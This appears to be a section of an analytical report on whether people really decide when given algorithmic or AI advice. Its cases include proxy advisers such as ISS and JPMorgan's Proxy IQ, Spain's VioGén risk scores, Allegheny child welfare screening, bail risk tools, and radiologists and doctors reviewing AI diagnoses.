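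Suppose three funds give social benefits weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.8, and care equally about their records. The adviser aims for the average weight, 0.3. A proposal has a social benefit of 3 and a financial return of −1. At a weight of 0.3 it is worth 0.2 (0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 1), so the adviser recommends it and all three funds vote for it. But it is worth −1 to the first fund and −0.6 to the second, so a majority would have rejected it if they had known the facts. Each fund is still right to follow the advice, because on average it does better that way than by voting without information. This can happen even if the adviser has no political agenda or conflict of interest.

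More competition can make the advice worse for the fund in the middle, whose vote matters most under majority rule. For example, five funds might have weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 1. A single adviser would aim for their average, 0.48, which is close to the middle fund's 0.4. If a rival takes the two funds with the highest weights, the first adviser will aim for the average of the other three, about 0.17, which suits the middle fund less well. In the model, the problem disappears once there are as many advisers as kinds of customer, and custom policies have a similar effect. ISS applied about 480 custom policies in 2025, and Glass Lewis plans to stop issuing a single set of standard recommendations from 2027.

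A rival can also expose a conflict of interest. ISS advises investors on how to vote at companies' meetings and also sells consulting services to companies. Lux and colleagues describe research by Tao Li, who found that ISS became tougher on its likely consulting clients, compared with other companies, after Glass Lewis began to cover them. Glass Lewis had no consulting business, so investors could use its advice to check ISS's. ISS keeps its client list secret, so Li had to guess from companies' size which ones were clients.

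### JPMorgan brings its adviser in-house

In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset management business stopped using outside proxy advisers for American companies and turned to its own AI platform, Proxy IQ. ESG Today's *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform* cites a company memo saying the platform would cover every aspect of the American voting process. *A Turning Point for Proxy Advisors* (Adams, Landau and colleagues, 2026) reports that it would analyse data from about 3,000 annual meetings. Wells Fargo announced a similar change the same month. Cooley's *First Institutional Investor to Stop Using Proxy Advisors?* describes JPMorgan's move as seemingly unusual because the company was giving up outside research as well as outside recommendations. That leaves its managers with less to compare Proxy IQ's advice against.

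ISS did not obviously lose influence over other investors. *Staying Alive* (Carter and Carlock, 2026) compared support for proposals that ISS favoured with support for those it opposed at S&P 500 companies in the first half of the year.

| Ballot | ISS went against management, 2025 | 2026 | Gap in support, 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive pay | 9.2% | 8.3% | 26 points | 28 points |
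| Social proposals | 15% | 13% | 18 points | 24 points |
| Governance proposals | 55% | 66% | 35 points | 23 points |
| Uncontested directors | 2.5% | 3% | 13.3 points | 12.6 points |

Carter and Carlock, of the consultancy Teneo, conclude that ISS's influence has not waned. But the gap in support grew where ISS opposed management less often and shrank where it did so more often, which could happen even if every investor ignored ISS. Suppose ISS opposes ten of 100 pay plans. Five of those get 60 per cent support, the other five are borderline and get 80 per cent, and the 90 plans it backs get 95 per cent, so the gap between the averages is 25 points. If ISS backs the borderline plans instead and no investor changes a vote, the gap grows to about 34 points.

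Daly had encouraged managers to try AI. In his January speech, he imagined an agent that could read hundreds of company filings, assess them against a manager's values, and produce recommendations "pretty much, for free". He added that people would need to review its output. Managers would have to pay for that review. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026) reports that he warned against replacing human judgement with AI that can carry out its own recommendations.

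Torrenzano (2026), in *Jamie Dimon’s bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow*, suggests that JPMorgan may be replacing the proxy advisers as gatekeeper. The bank has gained control over how it produces its recommendations, but that control may lie with the people who write the voting policy and configure the software. A portfolio manager who used to receive a recommendation from ISS may now receive one from Proxy IQ and have no more time to study it. She might even check it less, if she reasonably expects the bank's own system to match her aims more closely than ISS did.

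The people who write the voting policy may not fully control the recommendations either. Souther and Lee tested how often an AI applying ISS's published guidelines would make the same recommendations as ISS. They gave Meta's Llama 3.3 model the relevant guideline, the text of a shareholder proposal, and the statements for and against it. Across more than 5,000 proposals from 2009 to 2021, the model's recommendation matched ISS's about 74 per cent of the time. Much of that agreement could arise by chance, since two advisers who each supported a random 70 per cent of proposals would agree 58 per cent of the time.

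The model and ISS may have disagreed because the model made mistakes, ISS had information the model lacked, or ISS departed from its own guidelines. They agreed more often when the guidelines were explicit. Newer models would presumably make fewer mistakes, but where a guideline leaves the answer open, the vote will depend on how the developer trained the model. When a company had hired a governance consultant, ISS was more likely to oppose a proposal that the model supported. Souther and Lee stress that this doesn't prove anyone bought a recommendation, since the consultants may simply have supplied useful information. JPMorgan could run a similar check by having a second model apply its policy and sending any disagreements with Proxy IQ to a person.

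Mutual funds have to publish their votes every year, so outsiders can see whether JPMorgan's funds agree with ISS less often than before. If they do, ISS has probably lost influence over the bank, but the portfolio managers haven't necessarily gained any. To find out whether they have, JPMorgan could record managers' views of contested ballots before and after they see Proxy IQ's recommendation, or withhold the recommendation from some of them at random. If Proxy IQ's rules contain a cutoff like the one ISS used in 2010, researchers could compare votes on either side of it instead of running an experiment.

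Funds with different managers often hold shares in the same company, and those managers might disagree about a merger or a pay plan. If the published records show that JPMorgan's funds always vote the same way, even on the most contentious ballots, the individual managers probably have little say, whether the decision comes from Proxy IQ or from a central team.

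## Officials and judges who may depart from a computed score

Long before computers, governments relied on advisers who knew more than they did. In *Economy and Society* (1922), Max Weber compared a minister facing his trained officials to an amateur facing experts. He thought an absolute monarch was no better off, and gave the example of Frederick the Great of Prussia, whose officials ignored his decrees to abolish serfdom as a dilettante's passing ideas. Weber wanted parliaments to have the right to question officials and inspect their files, so that politicians would have information the officials hadn't selected for them.

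Even a well-informed minister may make worse decisions than her officials would. The way to find out is to compare the officials' advice, and her departures from it, with what happened afterwards. Economists have done this for the US central bank, and other researchers have tried it with officials and judges who get advice from a formula.

### Central bankers and their staff's forecasts

The FOMC, the committee that sets American interest rates, receives forecasts of inflation, unemployment and growth from the Federal Reserve's staff economists. Its members also make their own forecasts. Christina Romer and David Romer (2008), in *The FOMC versus the Staff*, compared both sets with what happened.

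Their method in effect treats the policymakers' forecast as the staff's forecast plus an adjustment. Suppose the staff predict 3 per cent inflation and the policymakers predict 3.4. If inflation averages 3.4 after adjustments like this, the policymakers knew something the staff didn't. If it averages 3, the adjustments were worthless, and if it averages less than 3, they went in the wrong direction. Romer and Romer found that someone who had both forecasts should largely ignore the policymakers' version. They also found signs that the policymakers had based some decisions on what the paper calls their "apparently useless information".

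On this evidence, the policymakers had real authority and used it badly. Christina Romer was more cautious in an interview with the Minneapolis Fed, where she called the work a first pass at the topic with limited data. *The FOMC versus the staff, revisited* (Binder and Wetzel, 2018) found that in more recent years policymakers had improved on the staff's forecasts. The improvement was largest when the economy was weak or uncertain, presumably when past patterns are least useful to the staff.

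Martin Ellison and Thomas Sargent objected to the comparison itself in *A Defence of the FOMC* (2012). They argued that the policymakers' forecasts described a bad scenario to guard against, while the staff's described the most likely one. A committee may sensibly prepare for 5 per cent inflation even if 3 per cent is more likely, and its forecast will then look like a mistake. Similarly, an official who departs from a computed score may be wrong about the facts, but she may also want something the score doesn't measure.

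### Unemployed people in three profiles

In May 2014, Poland's labour ministry introduced a scoring system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles. The profile determined what help they could get, such as job placement, training or an apprenticeship, according to Privacy International's *Poland profiles unemployed to determine access to job search assistance*. The system classed about a third of them as lacking "employment potential". This shut them out of most programmes, as *Changing social citizenship through information technology* explains.

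Officials at local job centres interviewed each person and could change the computed profile, but they reportedly did so in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. Accounts of the system mention a lack of time, fear of supervisors' reactions and a belief that the computer was more objective.

The officials may have agreed with most of the profiles, but they probably would not have agreed with 99 per cent after careful thought. If the formula put one person in ten in the wrong profile, officials who changed fewer than one profile in a hundred would have corrected less than a tenth of those mistakes, even if every change was right.

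The officials may have had more influence than this suggests, because they also entered the answers. An official who wanted to get someone onto a training course could choose answers that led to a better profile, and nobody would count it as an override.

The people who wrote the formula had more control than the officials who used it. They didn't disclose how it worked, and they didn't have to defend it in parliament as they would a law. Mazur found that the algorithm differed from the law far more than translating a law into software requires, and that the differences pointed to political decisions. Niklas, a legal scholar who studied the system, argues that governments should consider officials' discretion and the effects on citizens' rights when deciding whether to automate a decision at all. In 2018, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the ministry had used a regulation to set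 rules that belonged in a statute, and the government abolished profiling the following year.

### Spanish police can raise a risk level but not lower it

Spanish police have used a system called VioGén since 2007 to estimate whether a woman who reports violence by her partner or former partner will suffer it again. In the version introduced in 2019, an officer marked 35 indicators, such as threats or extreme jealousy, as present or absent. The system added up the weighted answers and assigned one of five risk levels, from "unappreciated" to extreme. Each level came with a set of protection measures.

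Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) reports that officers kept the computed level in 95 per cent of cases, and concludes that they were delegating their judgement to the system. The figure comes from a 2014 doctoral thesis, so it describes a much earlier version of the system.

The 95 per cent figure is weaker evidence of deference than it seems, because officers could raise a level but never lower it. It therefore includes cases where an officer thought the computed level was too high but had to keep it. The remaining 5 per cent may also be important, because police had made more than 7.1 million assessments by January 2025. If officers raised the level in 5 per cent of them throughout, they gave extra protection about 350,000 times.

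There are good reasons to let officers raise a score but not lower it. González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas (2018), in *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, the interior ministry's book on the system, argue that failing to protect a woman in serious danger is much worse than a false alarm, which need not restrict the accused man's rights because police measures mostly concern the woman. They also consider a statistical tool well suited to front-line officers who have to assess cases quickly.

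The argument doesn't extend to jailing men. Martínez Garay, García Ortiz and colleagues point out that about 11,000 cases carried VioGén's warning of possible lethal violence in an average month of 2024. They estimate that judges would have to jail about 846 men before trial to prevent one killing. A judge who treated the warning as a recommendation to detain would be misusing it, although it might be a very good reason to send a patrol.

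As in Poland, the designers made many of the important decisions in advance. In an earlier version, a woman whose answers added up to 21 was rated low risk, while a total of 22 meant medium risk. According to Eticas, the designers set the boundaries partly so that the number of women at each level would match the resources available to protect them. Lowering the medium-risk threshold to 20 would have given more women protection, even if every officer had judged every case the same way.

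An officer who wants to raise a level needs evidence that the form doesn't capture. Raising it also creates more work for a police force that may already be stretched. Eticas cites research suggesting that officers relied more on the computed levels when the pandemic increased their workload.

VioGén-2 replaced the original system in October 2024, and a new protocol took effect on 1 July 2025 (Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática, *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure*, 2025). Under this protocol, contained in the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the officer makes the final decision, whether or not she agrees with the system. But she must follow the protocol's rules, which still provide only for raising the risk level, so she has formal authority to add protection but not to reduce it.

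The protocol also abolished the "unappreciated" level, because some women given that rating later suffered serious attacks. The lowest level is now "low". Officers have up to 72 hours to complete the first assessment and can redo the form as they learn more. That should help them test the score, since they can check it against what neighbours say as well as a frightened woman's first account.

### Would more overrides have saved lives?

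In 2022, police in Madrid accepted a low-risk score that software had computed for Lobna Hemid and gave her no further protection, although they had the right to raise the risk level. Seven weeks later, her husband stabbed her to death. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) describes the software as so embedded in police work that it is hard to know where its recommendations end and human decisions begin.

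Madrid's regional government found that three of the last four women allegedly killed by partners or former partners in the region since October 2025 were at the low risk level. It has called for a thorough review of the questionnaire.

At the end of 2021, the two lowest levels contained 87 per cent of active cases, so these deaths don't show that the scores are useless. Martínez Garay and colleagues report that between 2015 and 2021 about 0.01 per cent of cases at the lowest level ended in a killing, compared with 0.02 per cent at the low level and 0.05 per cent at the levels above. With those rates and the 2021 mix of cases, about two-thirds of killings would involve women at the two lowest levels. Three out of four is close to what one would expect if the score still worked as well as it did before.

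It is also hard to tell whether an officer was right to raise a risk level, because the added protection can prevent an attack. If patrols keep the man away and he never attacks, the records look the same as they would after a false alarm.

In 2019, López-Ossorio and colleagues, some of them researchers at the interior ministry, tried to measure the effect of protection. They found 194 women whom the system had classified as at risk but whose cases police had closed, leaving them unprotected. The rate of repeat violence was 38.7 per cent in this group and 13.6 per cent among women with protection. But police had reopened all 194 cases after new complaints, so the men in these cases may have been more dangerous from the start.

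Researchers could make a better comparison using cases just above and below a boundary between risk levels, much like the cutoff used to measure ISS's influence on pay votes. Any abrupt difference in later violence at the medium-risk boundary would mostly be due to the additional protection. Researchers could use an estimate of that effect to begin working out how many of the officers' apparent false alarms were cases where protection had prevented an attack. They would need case records that the ministry hasn't made public.

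### Child welfare workers who caught wrong scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers at a child welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a program has given them a score from 1 to 20 for each report, calculated from hundreds of items in welfare, health and criminal justice records. If the predicted risk that the authorities will remove a child from home is high enough, the program marks the investigation as "mandatory". A worker can still decide against investigating, but only with a supervisor's approval.

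*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) covers 11,802 reports from before and after the program arrived, excluding those that workers were legally required to investigate. Workers investigated only 66 per cent of the cases that the program marked as mandatory, so they and their supervisors overrode about a third.

A software fault allowed the researchers to test whether workers could recognise bad advice. The program had wrongly read some records as zero, so it displayed incorrect scores, which the researchers later recalculated. Most of the errors were small, but some changed whether an investigation was mandatory. Workers investigated 57 per cent of the cases that the program wrongly marked for mandatory investigation and overrode it in the other 43 per cent.

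Workers were even better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have had a higher score and about 30 per cent of the others. They investigated cases that should have been mandatory, but whose displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low, about as often as cases that the program correctly marked as mandatory.

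This is close to the most direct test of real authority, because workers saw different advice about similarly risky cases and made much the same decisions. But the program did have some influence. Workers investigated 58 per cent of the highest-risk cases before it was introduced and 71 per cent afterwards. They investigated around 45 per cent of all reports in both periods, so they had shifted their attention towards families with high scores.

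The investigation results also suggest that departing from the low scores was sensible. Among investigated cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the county offered services to more than half of the families whose score was too low, but to only 15 per cent of the others. Overall, the share of investigations that led to services or joined an open case rose from 37 to 44 per cent after the program began.

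These figures are an imperfect measure of good decisions. The county's offer of services shows that a social worker thought a family needed help, but doesn't prove that a child was in danger. There is no such information about the families whom workers decided not to investigate, including all those in the overridden "mandatory" cases. The "correct" score is also only what the formula would have produced from accurate records. The study therefore shows that workers could often compensate for faulty data, but not whether they would improve on a program that was working properly.

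In a later experiment, reported in *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly varied whether child protection workers saw an algorithm's score. Access to the score reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by about 30 per cent. Hospitals record these admissions whether or not anyone investigates the family. The workers still made the decisions, and their notes suggest that the score left them more time to discuss details it didn't cover. If so, they contributed most by concentrating on information the algorithm lacked.

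### Judges and the people they don't release

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether to release the defendant before trial and whether to require money bail. Many courts give judges a score that predicts whether the defendant will miss his court date or commit another crime. A judge can depart from the score's recommendation in either direction, but if she detains someone despite a recommendation to release him, nobody learns what he would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

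Suppose the algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants, and the judge releases 80 and detains 20. Eight of the 80 commit another crime. If eight of the 20 would also have done so, she was very good at choosing whom to detain, but if only two would have, she did no better than chance. Her records would be the same in either case because they can't show what the detained defendants would have done if released.

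Other judges' records can help if the court assigns cases more or less at random. Suppose a lenient colleague is assigned 100 similar defendants and releases them all, and ten commit another crime. The first judge's 100 defendants would presumably have committed about ten crimes too if she had released them all. The 80 she did release committed eight, so the 20 she detained would have committed about two. That is the same 10 per cent rate as among those she released, so her overrides were no better than chance. If the colleague's 100 defendants had committed 16 crimes, the rate among the 20 she detained would have been about 40 per cent, and her overrides would have been very well chosen.

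*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) used a more sophisticated version of this comparison and found that 90 per cent of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm. They seemed to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and they were less likely to overreact to striking events.

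Barring judges from overriding the algorithm would improve decisions on average and for most judges, but it would also prevent the best judges' useful overrides. It might be better to show each judge how her past overrides compare with the algorithm's recommendations, though it would take many cases to tell a good judge from a lucky one.

### Giving the score to a judge at random

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which a judge received a risk score and a recommendation. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that this information made little overall difference to the judge's decisions or to what defendants did afterwards. The algorithm therefore had little, if any, real authority.

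The random assignment also avoids much of the selective labels problem, because researchers can measure the score's effect without knowing what any particular detained person would have done. Suppose a judge sees scores for one group of 1,000 defendants but not for another, and releases 700 from each. Of those released, 120 commit another crime in the group with scores and 140 in the group without. Because the groups are alike, about the same number in each would have offended if the judge had released everyone. With the score, she must therefore have detained about 20 more people who would have offended and about 20 fewer who wouldn't have.

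*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael et al., 2025) applied this reasoning to the Dane County trial and found that the recommendations hadn't made the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate. It also found that following them automatically would have produced worse decisions than leaving the decisions to the judge.

This seems to contradict the finding that nine judges in ten do worse than an algorithm when they override it. But the studies used different courts and different scores, and Angelova and colleagues also found a minority of judges who beat the algorithm. The Dane County score uses just nine facts, such as the defendant's age and past failures to appear, so a judge who reads the file can easily know something it leaves out.

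### Judges who went back to their old habits

In 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. If the score was low or moderate, they were supposed to release the defendant without money bail unless they gave a reason not to. Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that judges could have released about 90 per cent of defendants this way but initially did so for fewer than a third. The law slightly increased releases at first, but judges gradually returned towards their old habits. The small increase in releases came with somewhat more missed court dates and crimes by released defendants.

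Having to give a reason evidently did little to stop Kentucky's judges from departing from the score. But Alex Albright found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that an explicit recommendation to be lenient made them more lenient in borderline cases, beyond any effect of the score itself. She compared cases in which judges received an explicit recommendation with cases in which they didn't receive one. Her explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation is partly protected from blame if the defendant later commits a violent crime. Fund managers who vote as a proxy adviser recommends get similar protection.

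Judges in Virginia received risk scores when sentencing people for felonies. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that defendants with higher scores began to receive longer sentences and those with lower scores shorter ones. They found no robust evidence that the scores reduced reoffending, and judges seemed to use them less over time.

One reason is that the judges were lenient with young defendants, who are more likely to reoffend and therefore get high scores. This leniency is a mistake if the only aim is to prevent crime, but courts have long considered young people less blameworthy. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a shorter sentence may know that the defendant's risk is high. The score measures only risk, while the judge also considers blame, so in Aghion and Tirole's terms the score's α is low for these defendants. Ellison and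 Sargent's defence of the central bankers also applies here, because a test that counts only reoffending can't distinguish a judge who predicts badly from one who is merciful.

Mistakes in the advice show a similar pattern. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research on Maryland courts, where people sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. Judges were more likely to follow the mistake when it made the sentence for a violent crime too short, and they tended to discount recommendations that were too long.

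### Following the advice for some people and not others

An official who usually follows a score can still treat people unfairly through her choice of when to depart from it. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite Albright's earlier finding that Kentucky judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for black defendants than for white ones. Judges in counties with larger white populations also followed the recommendations more often. Both patterns widened the racial gap in who went to jail, even though the recommendations applied to everyone.

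Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call this behaviour "selective adherence", or following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), they tested for it in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants chose which teacher's contract a school should not renew. They saw a prediction of each teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with a warning sign that contradicted it.

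In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants showed no sign of deferring more to an algorithm than to an expert. The second, with 904 people, also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction about a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority, and again it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Replacing human advisers with software might not reduce this bias, because it comes from the person who receives the advice.

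The third experiment used 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities used a discriminatory algorithm and wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants may differ from the general public in other ways, and the experiment can't show whether any such alertness will last.

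Allegheny's workers don't seem to have had this problem. After the program began, they investigated more of the highest-risk cases among both black and white children, with a slightly larger increase for white children. They were also about as likely to investigate a high-risk case in a poor neighbourhood as in a richer one.

### Why some officials refuse more often

The formal difficulty of overriding a score doesn't explain how often officials do it.

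| Decider | How often they depart from the score | What they need in order to depart |
|---|---|---|
| Polish job centre officials | Under 1% of profiles | A decision to change the profile |
| Spanish police | About 5% of levels, always upwards | Evidence that the form doesn't capture |
| Allegheny call workers | 34% of "mandatory" investigations | A supervisor's approval |
| Kentucky judges | Most recommendations to release without money bail | A stated reason |

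Allegheny's workers faced the strictest formal rules for overriding a score, yet they did so far more often than officials in Poland, who seem to have faced the loosest. Supervisors in Allegheny evidently approved overrides fairly readily. Officials in Poland didn't need permission, but they feared how their supervisors would react. An organisation that wants humans to make the real decisions should therefore look at what happens to people who override a score, as well as at the rules for doing so.

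Professional independence is a better explanation. No supervisor reviews a judge's bail decisions one by one, and she can usually ignore a score without risking her job. But independence protects bad overrides as well as good ones, and Angelova and colleagues found many more bad ones. Public accountability may help, because research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that it reduces automation bias. It could also make a judge too cautious, since the public hears about defendants who commit crimes after release but almost never about harmless defendants who stayed in jail.

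Heavy workloads affect decision-makers differently depending on what is easiest for them. A police officer with too many cases can accept the computed level and move on. A busy bail judge can set the amount she has always set for that charge, which takes no more effort than reading the score. Kentucky's judges may have had little time for each case, but they fell back on habit rather than the algorithm. More time would help in either case only if decision-makers used it to look at the evidence.

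The type of task seems to matter less. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that research on automation bias has mostly studied tasks whose answers can in principle be checked, such as finding a fault in an aircraft or making a medical diagnosis. When predicting what others will do, people have more often shown the opposite tendency and ignored algorithms that are better than they are. Yet Polish officials and Spanish police, who were also making predictions about people, seldom changed the results.

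The clearest difference between good overrides and bad ones is whether the person had information the algorithm lacked. Allegheny's workers had the details of the call and could look up the original records, including those the program had misread. The best bail judges also seem to have used relevant facts of this kind. Spain's rule that officers must have evidence from outside the form is therefore sensible, though it would be more useful if they could use that evidence to raise or lower the score.

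How much of that information the program shows may matter. The Allegheny program displayed a score without the data behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have noticed the fault sooner if they had seen the incorrect inputs. But they might also have trusted the program's summary, stopped checking the original records, and so missed more families who needed help.

The workers in that study had also learned to judge calls before the program existed, so they knew how to read the records and reach a decision on their own. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start the job later will do as well. The county could find out by having new workers record a decision on some calls before they see the score.

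## Doctors who decide with an AI's opinion in front of them

Allegheny's call workers caught wrong scores partly because they had learned the job before the program existed. Doctors train for much longer, so they ought to be better at catching an AI's mistakes, and regulators count on them to do so. According to BMJ Future Health (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve an AI's output before anyone acts on it.

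Medicine is also a good field for testing the idea, because later tests often reveal the right diagnosis. Researchers can knowingly give doctors wrong advice and count how many follow it, which is much harder to do with bail decisions.

### Ignoring good advice and following bad advice

In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues varied whether radiologists saw an AI's predictions about a chest X-ray and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but on average the predictions didn't. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own reading. They also treated it as an independent second opinion, although it had read the same X-ray and tended to make mistakes on the same cases they did. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that it would usually be better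 to give a case to the radiologist alone or the AI alone than to a radiologist assisted by the AI.

In other experiments, doctors followed advice they should have rejected. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a 2004 study of mammograms in which experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong computer advice in 33 to 48 per cent of cases. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists were correct about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were about 82 and 45 per cent.

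These results are compatible, because a doctor who gives an accurate AI half the weight it deserves will benefit too little from its correct advice and may still be misled by its errors.

The technology in both 2023 experiments is now outdated, but doctors still follow wrong advice from newer systems. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues in which physicians received 20 hours of training in using AI, then each diagnosed six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT available. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. Patel, who writes a newsletter on medical technology, reports that these physicians scored 73.3 per cent on average, against 84.9 per cent for those with error-free suggestions. Qazi and colleagues estimate a somewhat larger loss of 14 points overall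 and 18 points for the physician's first-choice diagnosis.

If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the raw gap of 11.6 points means a loss of about 23 points on each of those cases. But the comparison group had good advice rather than no advice, so some of the gap is help that the group that saw the errors didn't get. The trial therefore can't show how much worse physicians did with the errors than they would have done alone.

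### A heart-sound AI that stopped working

An AI in a hospital may work well for months and then get worse, perhaps because of a technical fault or a change in the patients. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors would notice. Of their 48 participants, 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were resident physicians and 11 were more experienced. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI.

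The researchers scripted the AI's advice, though participants read at the start that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in testing. The advice was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten, and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something had broken.

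Participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block of ten to 58 per cent in the last. In the first block, they did worse than the AI would have done alone. In the other three blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than participants who had not yet seen its advice. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said it had.

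In the last block the AI was always wrong, so participants could be right only by rejecting its advice. They overrode it 58 per cent of the time, far more often than Spanish police or Polish job centre officials changed a score. Yet most participants didn't know that the AI had failed, and its advice was still making their answers worse. An auditor would probably mistake the high override rate for strong independence.

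### Judging before seeing the advice

A common remedy for automation bias is cognitive forcing, which here means making the doctor commit to a judgement before she sees the AI's advice. She then has to examine the evidence herself and has her own answer to compare with the AI's. Schlicker and colleagues randomly assigned half of their participants to work this way and the other half to see the advice first.

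Those who judged first did no better overall. In the last block, they were right 52 per cent of the time, against 65 per cent for those who saw the advice first. Each group had only 24 people and their scores varied widely, so the gap could plausibly be due to chance. The result is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but there was no sign of the benefit the researchers had predicted.

The judge-first group also shows the AI's influence most directly, because its members answered every question both before and after seeing the advice. Their accuracy before seeing it stayed about the same throughout, so they weren't simply getting tired or hearing harder recordings. In the last block, anyone who switched to the AI's answer replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Some participants did this even though they had already written down their own answer, which should have changed the outcome.

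Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the participants came to doubt themselves instead of the AI. Their confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, although those answers were as accurate as before.

At first, it was reasonable for participants to doubt themselves. Suppose a doctor is right 80 per cent of the time and believes the AI is right 96 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, she should expect to disagree with it about 22 times in 100, and it should be right in 19 of those cases, so she would be sensible to switch to its answer. But if the AI is always wrong, she will disagree with it about 80 times in 100, far too often for a system that is 96 per cent accurate. A participant who had kept count could have worked out that the AI had failed. The number of disagreements was one of the few clues participants had, because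 they were never told which of their answers were right.

The experiment has important limits. Participants didn't examine patients or see any other clinical information, and more than a third were still students, though experience didn't affect the results. The AI got worse in the same order for everyone, and much faster than most real systems would. No group worked with an AI that stayed reliable. The mismatched pictures appeared only in the last block, so their effect can't be separated from that of the wrong advice.

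Other evidence on cognitive forcing is mixed. Schlicker and colleagues cite earlier work outside medicine in which it reduced reliance on bad advice, but Amoei and colleagues cite a 2014 trial in which training medical students in such techniques didn't reduce their diagnostic errors. Amoei and colleagues still recommend that doctors judge first, or at the same time as the AI, and that the hospital send disagreements to a second doctor who has seen neither answer. This arrangement wouldn't depend on the first doctor having the confidence to insist on their own answer.

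When the doctor judges first, her answer can also bias the AI's advice if the AI sees it. After a trial by Everett and colleagues, which Amoei and colleagues describe, the researchers examined a sample of 58 cases. The AI repeated every diagnosis on the doctor's list in 48 per cent of cases when it answered second, but in 3 per cent when it answered first. A doctor who gets her own list back may take it as confirmation. The hospital can avoid this by keeping her answer from the AI until both have finished.

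### Finding out whether reviewers catch errors

Unlike the participants with headphones, real doctors can order another test. Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* reports on a device that listens for heart failure. Two-thirds of the people it flagged were found not to have the condition after a further blood test or heart scan. A clinic that recorded those results would soon know how often the device raised false alarms, but it would learn much less about the patients the device wrongly cleared, because most would have no further test.

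Neely (2026) proposes in *A human in the loop is not a control* that organisations plant known errors among the AI's recommendations and measure how many their reviewers catch. This is a good idea because it directly tests whether reviewers would reject bad advice. If a doctor missed a planted error, the hospital would have to remove it before it reached a patient.

The hospital also needs to know how often a reviewer rejects correct advice, because one who rejected every recommendation would catch every planted error and still be useless. This rate matters more as the AI improves.

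### When an override helps

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents discuss a case much as a panel of doctors would. It starts with a little information about a patient, asks questions, orders tests and decides when it has enough information. It correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36 per cent for general physicians who could use reference materials. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) also reports that the system scored 80 per cent on more typical emergency cases, while the physicians scored 47 per cent.

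The test was harder for the physicians than their usual work. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) points out that the cases were simulated and that the physicians weren't specialists working together, as often happens on cases like these. Park (2026) reports for the Korean news site iNews24 that Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Even so, the AI's lead is large, and doctors may soon have to review the work of systems that are much better at diagnosis than they are.

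Suppose a physician who would be right 36 per cent of the time on her own reviews an AI's diagnoses in 100 of the hard cases. The AI is right 83 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The AI will be wrong in 17 cases, and she can correct only the six or so where she knows the right answer. In another 53 cases the AI will be right and she will be wrong, so overriding it would replace a correct diagnosis with an incorrect one.

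| When she overrides the AI | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes introduced | Right diagnoses out of 100 |
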